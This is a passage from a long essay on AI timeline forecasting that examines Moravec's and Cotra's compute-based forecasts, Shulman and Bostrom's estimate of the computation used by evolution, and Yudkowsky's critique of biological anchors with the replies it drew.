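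The rule describes actual forecasts poorly. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten lists waits of 22 years for Moravec in 1988, 22 for the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2001 and 30 for Vinge. The figure for Moravec comes from the date of 2010 in Yudkowsky's dialogue, which Moravec's own texts don't support, and a forecast of 2028 would make it 40. Alexander also reports Matthew Barnett's regression on AI Impacts' collected predictions. The full set did not fit the rule well. After Barnett removed every prediction of a date after 2100, a step he called arbitrary, the fit was tolerable, with a median wait of 25 years, but removing the longest forecasts was bound to shorten the waits. Alexander thought it roughly true that the average predicted date had moved later by about a year per year since 1960, but not clearly true since 1980.

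### The comfort of a distant date

Yudkowsky used Platt's rule mainly against Cotra's 2020 report, whose median date was about thirty years away. His character says that its adjustable parameters had allowed "OpenPhil" to hit a "psychologically overdetermined" number. This is the opposite of the charge against Moravec. A date thirty years ahead is close enough to justify research but far enough away to sound sober, and a large foundation might prefer it to a date that people would ridicule. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with earlier forecasts in this way did little to undermine it.

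The accusation came up again in 2026, in the comments on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten. One reader suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking "that most people are doing most of the time", not to deceit. A reply, apparently from Alexander, objected that she had little freedom to adjust the parameter, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote.

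The passage from Cotra that Alexander quotes in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective shows that she had slightly more freedom than that. Her main source had found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months. She assumed a halving time of two to three years instead, reasoning that narrow tasks with clear benchmarks are easier to improve, and this made her forecast later. She also named a second study, covering six fields, that she had chosen not to examine in detail. But she described all of this openly, said she had spent less time on this parameter than on the others, and expected many readers to change it. That openness is some evidence that she was not steering towards a fixed answer.

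Her later behaviour is also ambiguous. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, which shortened the wait from about thirty years to eighteen, so her forecast stopped fitting Platt's rule within two years. The reader who raised the charge pointed out that her estimate had moved in the same direction as opinion around her. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events, as the reader also noted. But she changed her estimate before the release of ChatGPT, which shifted opinion far more. The reader conceded that the social pressure hypothesis is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

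Alexander says all AI forecasters face bad criticisms, including that they predict AI so far off that nobody can check, or that they predict it early because they hope it will let them live forever. If early dates are taken as wishful thinking and late ones as timidity, no date can count in a forecaster's favour. Another commenter had repeatedly tried adjusting forecasts for the forecasters' motives, and found this easy to justify but "actively misleading".

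### A wish or an assumption of the time

Vinge is the closest available substitute for the men in Kunda's experiment, because he had roughly the same information as Moravec but wanted something else. He thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence might mean human extinction, and wrote that he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He nevertheless based his forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, much as Moravec did, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most of that range is earlier than Moravec's dates for human-level machines.

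Vinge also provides the best evidence on the other side. He thought writing the software would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so intelligent machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. He was writing about the work of finding the program and did not mention the computation needed to train it. But five years after *Mind Children*, he had seen, without needing any knowledge of deep learning, that matching the brain's speed might not be enough.

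He also describes an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held at Thinking Machines Corporation, which built parallel computers. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion, because single neurons might compute far more than people believed. In Vinge's account, they were arguing about how much computation a brain performs, which is what Moravec had estimated. This makes the focus on the computation needed to run a mind seem like a habit that forecasters shared, but the participants probably also hoped that someone would build a thinking machine, so wishful thinking may have influenced them too.

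John McCarthy is a better comparison because he rejected Moravec's view that computing power was the main obstacle. In 1976 he had every reason to look for requirements that Moravec had overlooked, but he named only the need for new ideas. Since McCarthy was a sceptic and overlooked the same thing, Moravec's enthusiasm explains little of the oversight.

Moravec plausibly had a motive to expect AI early, but there is no sign that it changed his conclusion. The young Yudkowsky certainly had such a motive, but he had also learned the method from a book that already contained the gap. A letter or draft showing that either of them saw that the computation needed for training would delay AI, and set it aside without a reason, would be real evidence of wishful thinking. So would proof that they had examined arguments for a late date more critically than arguments for an early one. Yudkowsky's "OpenPhil"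 contains neither kind of evidence.

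## How the cost of repeating evolution was calculated, 2004 to 2020

Moravec's estimate comes from his own books and papers, but the evolutionary figure of 10^43 operations can't be traced to a published calculation. Yudkowsky remembers coming across it around 2006, and his dialogue attributes it only to "Somebody on the Internet".

According to Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) estimated one input to the calculation, the number of creatures that have lived on Earth, very roughly at between 10^30 and 10^40. Baum, a computer scientist, was arguing that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force. A genome as long as the human one has three billion letters, each with four possible values. The number of possible genomes therefore has about 1.8 billion digits, and even 10^40 trials would cover almost none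 of them.

Converting a number of creatures into a number of operations requires an estimate of how much computation each creature performs in its lifetime. A tiny worm that performs 10,000 operations a second and lives for two weeks performs about 10^10. If all of Baum's creatures had been like that, the total would be between 10^40 and 10^50. This is a rough upper bound, because most of them were presumably bacteria, which have no neurons. The range includes the figure of 10^43 posted in 2006, but it is wide enough to include almost any estimate someone might have made then.

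### Counting neurons instead of creatures

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had both argued that engineers can produce intelligence because blind evolution did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who studied the long-term effects of AI, wanted to test this argument. In one version of it, engineers could run an evolutionary algorithm on a fast enough computer, so Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast the computer would have to be.

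The calculation left out most of the history of life, because an engineer with electric power does not need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. If the discoveries that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history covers less than a billion years. This limit also excludes the 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today. The remaining organisms are mostly small animals, including about 10^19 insects.

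In an evolutionary algorithm, scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation. Scoring an animal's intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain while it develops, learns and acts, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. A honeybee has just under a million, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They gave every insect as many as a fruit fly, which they considered generous:

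10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons.

They multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Before agriculture, there were fewer than ten million people, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, so humans contributed fewer than 10^18 neurons, under a ten-millionth of the total.

The computation needed for each neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that divides each neuron into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much as that. A model that represents groups of neurons together might take only one to ten FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom supposed that the computer had to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which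 multiplies the required speed by a billion. Their result was 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

The upper figure follows from the paper's inputs, but the lower one, 10^31 FLOP/s, is a thousand times smaller than those inputs imply. At one FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 10^25 neurons with a billionfold speed-up requires 10^34 FLOP/s.

The difference affects their conclusion about Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and faster computing. The fastest computer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate adds fifteen orders of magnitude, which would just reach 10^31. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century would not close the gap. This is clearer with the corrected figure, which would take about 120 years to reach, while their upper figure would take almost 190.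 Bostrom used the same range in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared it with a Chinese supercomputer about three times as fast as the K computer.

### Cotra's ten million billion seconds of worms

Cotra used a shorter formula in 2020, multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation in all nervous systems at a typical moment. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals diverged from other complex life. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down to 10^16.

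For the number of animals, she relied on a blog post about wild animal populations. It suggested that between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. Nematodes are small roundworms, and the best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. Cotra assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, so

10^21 nematodes × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

and

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

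Nematodes account for most of the total because they are so numerous and have existed for so long. On Cotra's figures, a human brain does a hundred billion times as much computation as a nematode, so seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But ten million people, more than were alive before agriculture according to Shulman and Bostrom, would have performed only 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth as much as the worms. Humans have also existed for only about 300,000 years, or 10^13 seconds, so before agriculture they contributed at most about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolutionary total. That total, 10^41 FLOP, is therefore roughly proportional to the estimate for a nematode and almost unaffected by the estimate for a human brain.

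Cotra used living nematodes, which are cousins of humans rather than ancestors, as a stand-in for her "average ancestor". Shulman and Bostrom note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which was also an ancestor of nematodes, was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. By Cotra's dates, our ancestors were at that stage for at most the first 40 million years of the period she counted. Applying nematode population sizes only to those years reduces the total by a factor of fifteen, to about 7 × 10^39 FLOP. Later ancestors had larger brains but probably much smaller populations. The figure of 10^41 is therefore better understood as the computation in all animals than as that in the line leading to humans.

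Cotra did not investigate these numbers closely and said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, checked the total with a different method based on thermodynamic limits and put its upper bound at 2 × 10^40 FLOP. This differs from Cotra's total by a factor of five, which is small compared with her own uncertainty of many orders of magnitude.

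### Why the totals differ

Texts about this dispute put evolution's total computation at 10^41, 10^43 or 10^45 FLOP. The first figure is Cotra's median and the second is Yudkowsky's recollection. The third is derived from the range of rates that Shulman and Bostrom published, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Over a year, those rates give totals of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 10^45.

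*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra in effect assumed 3 × 10^23 neurons at 33 FLOP/s each. The other rows of the table use Shulman and Bostrom's numbers, with different FLOP/s per neuron.

| Calculation | Neurons alive | FLOP/s per neuron | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 | 33 | 10^16 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, neurons grouped together | 10^25 | 1 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^41 |
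| Shulman and Bostrom, with Cotra's cost per neuron | 10^25 | 33 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^43 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10^25 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^51 |

Combining Cotra's figure for computation per neuron with the older neuron count gives 10^43, the figure Yudkowsky remembers. This is a coincidence, because both calculations came after 2006, but it shows that someone could easily have reached that number with ordinary assumptions. The neuron counts and durations account for only two of the ten orders of magnitude between the first row and the last. Almost all of the rest comes from the choice of how closely to simulate a neuron, which studying animal populations can't settle.

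### The lifetime anchor and the weights

Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train AI. She treated each as a probability distribution and combined them, weighting each by how plausible she found it, so 10^41 FLOP was not her forecast. All the medians assume the methods of 2020.

| Hypothesis | Median training cost, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
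| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | None | 10% |

The neural network hypotheses start from a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and extrapolate from existing systems to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in the horizon, or how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra's central values for the horizon were about half a minute, nine hours and a year. Under the genome anchor, the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but each piece of feedback is assumed to take years to arrive.

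The median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher than the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra calculated for a person growing up. Her doubts about whether machines could learn as efficiently as children account for a factor of a thousand, and an argument about markets accounts for the other factor of ten. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly a million dollars. Cotra reasoned that if a slightly larger run could transform the economy, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and was one of her reasons for giving that anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

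She gave the evolution anchor only 10 percent because it assumes that human designers have made almost no improvement on natural selection. She was much more confident that 10^41 FLOP would be enough, and put the chance of needing more at 10 percent. She thought someone could defend 25 percent, but could not see how anyone would defend 50 percent.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes whether averaging such guesses produces knowledge. A Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses, often comes within a factor of ten of the truth, but only if its author understands how the quantities are connected. Cotra's multiplication of worms by seconds plausibly meets this condition, because the total computation in nervous systems equals the number of animals times the rate of computation in each times the duration. But the 10 percent weight is a judgment about how AI research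 relates to evolution, and counting animals does not help to set it.

### The cost of a world

Both calculations cover only the activity of animals' nervous systems. A complete simulation would also have to include an environment, because a simulated worm needs food and a place to search for it.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a program that repeats evolution would have to keep track of the world, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. He did not know how detailed that world would have to be. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which he estimated takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s to run, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere.

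The computation needed to simulate the animals' environments depends on how many animals can share a world. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate do as much computation as twenty trillion copies of Minecraft. If fifty million worms shared each copy, simulating the worlds would double the total. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would rise fifty-million-fold, to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Sempere quotes Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the essay, as saying that an extra 10 percent would be within the model's precision, but a factor of 10^10 would be "a disaster".

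Cotra expected running an environment to take much less computation than running the agent inside it. According to a reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, this expectation is reasonable for her other anchors, which assume training environments like today's, but much harder to justify for evolution.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and counts every atom. It argues that because selection acts on DNA, computation in neurons is no more important than what happens in the heart, the gut or the surroundings. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, ten billion people, a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and one calculation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 calculations, although the essay gives 10^70. But if neurons matter only through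 their effect on survival, an engineer might replace the simulation of both neurons and atoms with a test of ability that needs less computation. Shulman and Bostrom took this view, and thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

### Planets where evolution failed

Earth's total could also be too low if Earth was lucky. If only one planet in a million with similar life produces human-level intelligence, an engineer who reran evolution would need about a million attempts, and 10^41 FLOP would become 10^47. Evolution's success here doesn't by itself rule this out, because every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and they consider odds as bad as one in 10^1000.

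How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question about probability, which a coin toss can illustrate. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would be in one of those rooms after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also count your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you consider your room number, and even odds once you do.

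The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence does not indicate how easily intelligence evolves, so researchers need evidence that observers would not inevitably find.

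Some of that evidence comes from the octopuses, crows and elephants that had encouraged Moravec. Human observers would exist whether or not these animals had developed complex learning, memory and tool use, so the fact that they did suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to such abilities did not take extraordinary luck. But these animals' brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence, and the animals share ancestors whose features may themselves have been lucky.

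The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. Suppose that intelligence required *n* very improbable steps in sequence. Of the planets that complete all the steps while still habitable, roughly *f*^*n* do so within the first fraction *f* of their habitable period. Humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period. If seven steps were needed, 0.8^7 or 21 percent of successful planets would have finished this early, but if a hundred were needed, only about two in ten billion would have. Hundreds of lucky steps are therefore very unlikely. The argument doesn't limit how improbable each step was, so even one could enormously increase the computation needed to repeat evolution. An engineer who starts with artificial neurons may be able to skip such a step if it came before the first neurons.

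### Work a designer can leave out

Other corrections lower the estimate, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. Where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to be useful. Much selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies and also set a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests, much as Minsky had recommended for learning machines.

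Cotra agreed that designers could do better than evolution, so she skewed her evolutionary distribution towards lower values, but she left its centre at 10^41 FLOP. She called keeping the centre there partly "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed, such as the chemistry of early animals with very few neurons. She also noted that a large reduction would put the evolution anchor below her long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which seemed odd because the evolution anchor assumes less efficient methods.

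She had some evidence of how large the savings might be. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than all the animals on Earth perform in one second. If computation were all that mattered, the program should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals, but it played StarCraft well. This comparison covers one narrow skill, and Shulman and Bostrom did not have it in 2012, when they wrote that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Given their upper figure for evolution's computation and the speed of the K computer, a one-year rerun of evolution would be about 154 years away with a saving of five orders of magnitude, and about 20 years away with a saving of 25.

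## Whether the evolutionary estimate was foreseeably too high

Hardly anyone in this dispute expects engineers to need as much computation as evolution used. The participants disagree about whether someone in 2006 who read the figure of 10^43 operations should have known that it was too high, and about how much that knowledge would have improved a forecast.

### Why a cheaper method was likely

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's character gives his reasons in scattered replies. Put in order, they make this argument:

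1. Someone who knows nothing about how minds work could still, in principle, produce one by repeating evolution.
2. Researchers learn more about minds and algorithms over time, and they seldom lose what they have learned.
3. The least computation with which anyone knows how to produce a mind therefore tends to fall.
4. Nobody will be able to afford 10^43 operations for a very long time, so researchers will learn a great deal first.
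5. The first human-level AI will therefore probably need far less than 10^43 operations.

The size of the evolutionary estimate, 10^43 operations, is part of the case against it. BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2006, could perform about 10^22 operations in a year, so it would have needed 10^21 years to reach that total. At roughly 200 million operations per joule, it would have used as much energy as the sun gives off in four years. If computers kept improving a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec had estimated, a machine that could finish in one year would arrive in about 2146. The estimate would be a good forecast only if nobody found a method that needed far less computation in those 140 years. Researchers might well use a method that needs ten times the available computing power before anyone finds a better one, but it is hard to imagine this happening with a method that needs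 10^21 times as much. Yudkowsky's character says of the more efficient methods that "it was obvious in advance that they must exist". He compares AI researchers to shoppers, who buy where goods are cheapest and arrive soonest.

AI researchers have often moved to methods that use more computation. Yudkowsky himself notes that training a huge network takes far more computation than earlier methods did, but requires less knowledge from the programmer. This is compatible with his claim about accumulating knowledge. As people learn more, they need less computation to get any given result, while cheaper computers let them use more computation to get new results.

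People do not always find a shortcut, either. AES-128, an encryption standard that the US government adopted in 2001, has about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and the best published attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying them all. But its designers worked hard to rule out shortcuts, whereas nobody had done that for intelligence, and researchers already knew several ways natural selection was wasteful.

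Yudkowsky published some of these about a year after he says he dismissed the figure. His November 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* explains how slowly a useful gene spreads. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 770 generations. He also repeats the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution could not do in a billion years. The essay is about biology, not AI forecasts, so it doesn't confirm that he rejected a particular number in 2006. But he wrote it before deep learning succeeded, so he can't have formed this view of evolution in hindsight.

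### What naming gradient descent would have required

Yudkowsky does not claim to have foreseen the success of gradient descent, which he thinks only a few neural-network researchers could have done. Backpropagation was already twenty years old in 2006, but few people knew that it could train much larger networks than anyone had yet trained. In July of that year, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov reported a way to train networks with several hidden layers. They first trained the layers one at a time, using the two-layer networks that some Netflix entrants also used, then adjusted the whole network with backpropagation.

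To predict modern AI from that result, a forecaster would have had to expect at least three more things. The networks had to keep improving as researchers added layers and data, although Yudkowsky recalls that even a dozen layers seemed ridiculous at the time. The hardware had to become cheap enough, and Nvidia did not release its tools for general computing on graphics chips until 2007. Finally, training networks to reduce some simple, measurable error had to give them general abilities. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word in a text, but they used only about 14 million words of news, whereas GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion word fragments. A forecaster who gave each of these developments one chance in three, and treated them as independent, would have put the probability of all three at about 4 percent.

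Even the researchers who knew how to train deep networks did not know all the details. They had been preparing the layers separately, but by 2012 they could train the networks from random starting weights, and they soon dropped the separate preparation.

A reader in 2006 only had to expect that somebody would find a method needing less computation to think 10^43 too high. Yudkowsky gives a similar example from 2021, a technique called mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each input. He offered it as an illustration of how the computation required might fall, but doubted that it would succeed, and added that he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising. Developers have since made it a common feature of large language models. He correctly expected the requirement to fall but misjudged this technique, which fits his claim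 that direction is easier to predict than method. Google researchers reported in January 2021 that the technique could make training up to seven times faster, which is less than one order of magnitude and small by the standards of this dispute.

### How far the estimate should have fallen

An artificial example shows how much follows from the direction alone. Suppose that 10^43 operations would certainly be enough to produce a mind, and that 10^22, one childhood at Moravec's 1988 rate, is the least that could work. A forecaster who knows nothing else gives every factor of ten between them the same probability. There are 21 such factors, so the chance that the true cost is within a factor of ten of evolution's total is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. The median lies halfway between the exponents:

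(43 + 22) / 2 = 32.5, or about 3 × 10^32 operations.

The forecaster has lowered the estimate by more than ten orders of magnitude without knowing of any particular method. But the result depends on how likely 10^43 is to be enough. In the next table, the remaining probability is again spread evenly from 10^22 to 10^43. The last column is calculated from what BlueGene/L could do in a year, assuming that computers improve a thousandfold every twenty years.

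| Chance that 10^43 is not enough | Median cost, operations | Wait from 2006 until a computer could do this in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 × 10^32 | 70 years |
| 10% | 5 × 10^33 | 78 years |
| 25% | 10^36 | 93 years |
| 50% | 10^43 | 140 years |

Cotra could not see how anyone would defend a 50 percent chance of needing more than her evolutionary total, but anyone who thinks 10^43 is as likely to be too low as too high has to defend such a chance. In the dialogue, the character Humbali takes this view, wanting to widen the range of uncertainty while keeping its centre at 10^43. Neither Shulman and Bostrom nor Cotra made their overall forecasts that way, so the main published estimates did not contain the error that Yudkowsky finds most ludicrous.

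The best reason to allow for more computation is that engineers might also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. In the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Sempere's essay on this problem, one commenter imagined one graphics card for each of ten billion human-sized creatures. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per card, the total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, half of Cotra's estimate for all nervous systems. The commenter thought that worms mattered little, and would not have been surprised if engineers could reduce the computation for the simulation by another six orders of magnitude. On those assumptions, simulating the surroundings would hardly change the total.

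Spreading the probability evenly is the weakest step in the calculation, and readers of Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky argued over it at length. One defended it as a starting point. If 10^43 operations are enough for a task and 10^23 are not, he would give even odds that 10^33 are enough until he learned something more. He added that reductions of this size are routine in the study of algorithms. His opponent answered that programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but a 10^10-fold speedup nearly always comes from a different kind of algorithm, and the number of operations it needs is unrelated to the old one's. If so, it makes little difference whether repeating evolution would take 10^43 operations or 10^70.

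The puzzle of the hidden switches, which evolutionary search handles badly, supports the opponent. Trying every subset means checking about 10^30 possibilities, while solving equations takes about a million operations. Someone who guessed the logarithmic midpoint, 10^18, would have been a trillion times too high. The defender replied that the ceiling still matters a little. If it is 20 orders of magnitude above what people can afford, each order of magnitude gets a probability of 5 percent, and if it is 40 orders above, each gets 2.5 percent. Learning the total for 600 million years of evolution might therefore lead a forecaster to double the probability they give to AI arriving with the next tenfold increase in computation, which is a useful but small gain.

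In the first row of the table, the forecaster halves the expected wait from 140 years to 70 and still expects AI in about 2076. Knowing the direction of the error would have improved the forecast, but the predicted date would still have been decades away.

### The same argument in 1988

"OpenPhil" objects that the same reasoning would have led a critic in 1988 to call Moravec's figure too high and expect AI before 2010, which would have made the forecast worse. The objection is serious because Yudkowsky presents his argument as one he could use without knowing what would happen, and a critic who used it that way in 1988 would have been wrong. Yudkowsky admits that the objection partly describes his own youthful hope of building AI by 2005.

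His character accepts part of the conclusion, and says he told the imaginary Moravec that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. One of his reasons is that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about 100 successive steps in a quick task such as recognising an object. A computer can perform billions of steps in succession and can also imitate many slow processors working at once, but slow processors can't always replace a long sequence of steps. He adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* thinks his specific claims about biological inefficiency are wrong, or at least easy to contest.

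Yudkowsky holds a strong version of this view. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer performed about 10^8 instructions per second, a hundred-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

The character also replies that Moravec's number was useless for predicting a date. A date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge about AI grows, and how much computation people need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. If his number is irrelevant, it doesn't matter whether it was too high or too low. But the character also calls evolution's total "just not a relevant fact". He can't use irrelevance to escape the objection and still insist that evolution's total was predictably too high as an estimate of what AI would need, unless he gives a reason that applies to only one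 of the numbers.

There is such a reason, although the dialogue does not state it directly. Let *C*(*t*) be the least computation with which people at time *t* know how to produce a mind. Evolution has produced minds, so if people could repeat it with 10^43 operations, *C*(*t*) is at most 10^43 at every date and falls as they learn more. Moravec's rate, even multiplied by the length of a childhood, measures only the computation that a finished design performs, and nobody in 1988 had the design. *C*(1988) could therefore have been far above 10^22, and someone who knew that it was falling still could not have said when it would reach 10^22. One childhood's computation may be more than a person with perfect knowledge would need and far less than anyone needed in 1988, while evolution's total is too high in both cases.

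The contrast is one of degree, since nobody in 2006 could have written a complete program for repeating evolution either. Researchers would still have had to decide what to simulate and how to test the results. But they knew the main steps and had tried them on small problems, while they were still trying to discover the main steps of a child's learning. With this restriction, the argument from accumulating knowledge lowers only estimates based on a procedure that people have good reason to think would work.

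The real Open Philanthropy did not treat Moravec's forecast as a foreseeable mistake. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that in 1990 he and Cotra would have chosen a somewhat later date than Moravec, but only because they tend to ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic claim. They would not have rejected his method. Karnofsky thinks Moravec forecast 2010 to 2020, which is earlier than Moravec's own texts suggest, and still finds the forecast impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

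### Upper bounds and their use

"OpenPhil" presents Yudkowsky with a dilemma about Cotra's median date of 2050. If a neural network of the kind she describes would work with about the computation she estimates, her dates are a soft upper bound, and better methods will probably bring AI sooner. If such a network would not work, AI might need more computation than she thinks, and nobody can call her dates predictably too late. Yudkowsky had wanted to say both that her method was worthless and that its results were biased in a known direction.

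His character concedes that "there's some justice to that" and now holds that biological estimates by themselves provide very little evidence about when AI will arrive. He separately thinks Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own understanding of AI. Given his concession, this argument alone gives people who don't share that understanding no reason to change Cotra's dates.

The two sides also disagreed about whether scaling up would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a network built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even at the size of a brain, and called the opposite assumption "probably false". Karnofsky thought it "probably true" that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further work, could lead to transformative AI.

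The dilemma mostly doesn't apply to the evolutionary total. In 2021 nobody had seen a neural network with human-level general intelligence, but evolution had produced people. Someone can therefore consistently say that 10^43 operations would probably be enough and that AI will probably need fewer. Yudkowsky could have given up his claim about 2050 and kept the one about 2006.

Open Philanthropy's defence of biological anchors relies on this use of them. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he finds the method very useful, although he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Cotra reasoned that by the time people can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. This makes her probabilities somewhat too low for any given year, but she thought other factors biased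 them upwards, and she presented the result as a rough central estimate. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that her probabilities were too low.

Karnofsky suspects that the person who posted 10^43 in 2006 also meant it as a soft upper bound. In Yudkowsky's version, however, "Somebody on the Internet" concludes from the figure that AI is not coming any time soon. That conclusion requires a lower bound, because the true cost might be far below an upper bound. If Yudkowsky's version is accurate, the main mistake was in the inference, and a more accurate total would not have corrected it.

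Carl Shulman used evolution's total for nearly the opposite purpose in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that forecasters should pay particular attention to computation because its supply had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. In his view, evolution's total mostly rules out the very highest estimates of the computation AI will need, provided that fossils and other evidence make it unlikely that intelligence depended on enormous luck. People's advantages over evolution should then lower the range further. He also thought a system with less computing power than an insect's brain was unlikely to be enough.

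If the remaining probability is spread fairly evenly over the factors of ten, AI is most likely to arrive when people are increasing their computation fastest. In the example with 21 factors of ten, suppose the largest projects grow from 10^22 to 10^28 operations in a few decades. They cover six of the 21, so the chance that human-level AI becomes feasible in that period is about 29 percent. A ceiling of 10^43 therefore still allows a substantial chance of AI fairly soon.

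A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* doubted that the ceiling has any practical use. He argued that evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that we can't infer anything about the resources one will need from what the other used, and that the ceiling is too high to affect a timeline. Someone, apparently Karnofsky, replied that even the evolution anchor alone implied about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century in Cotra's model. The chance is that high because the model also includes cheaper computers, larger budgets and better algorithms. The same person added that the difference between the two methods is no strong reason to reject the guess that human research will need no more computation than evolution did.

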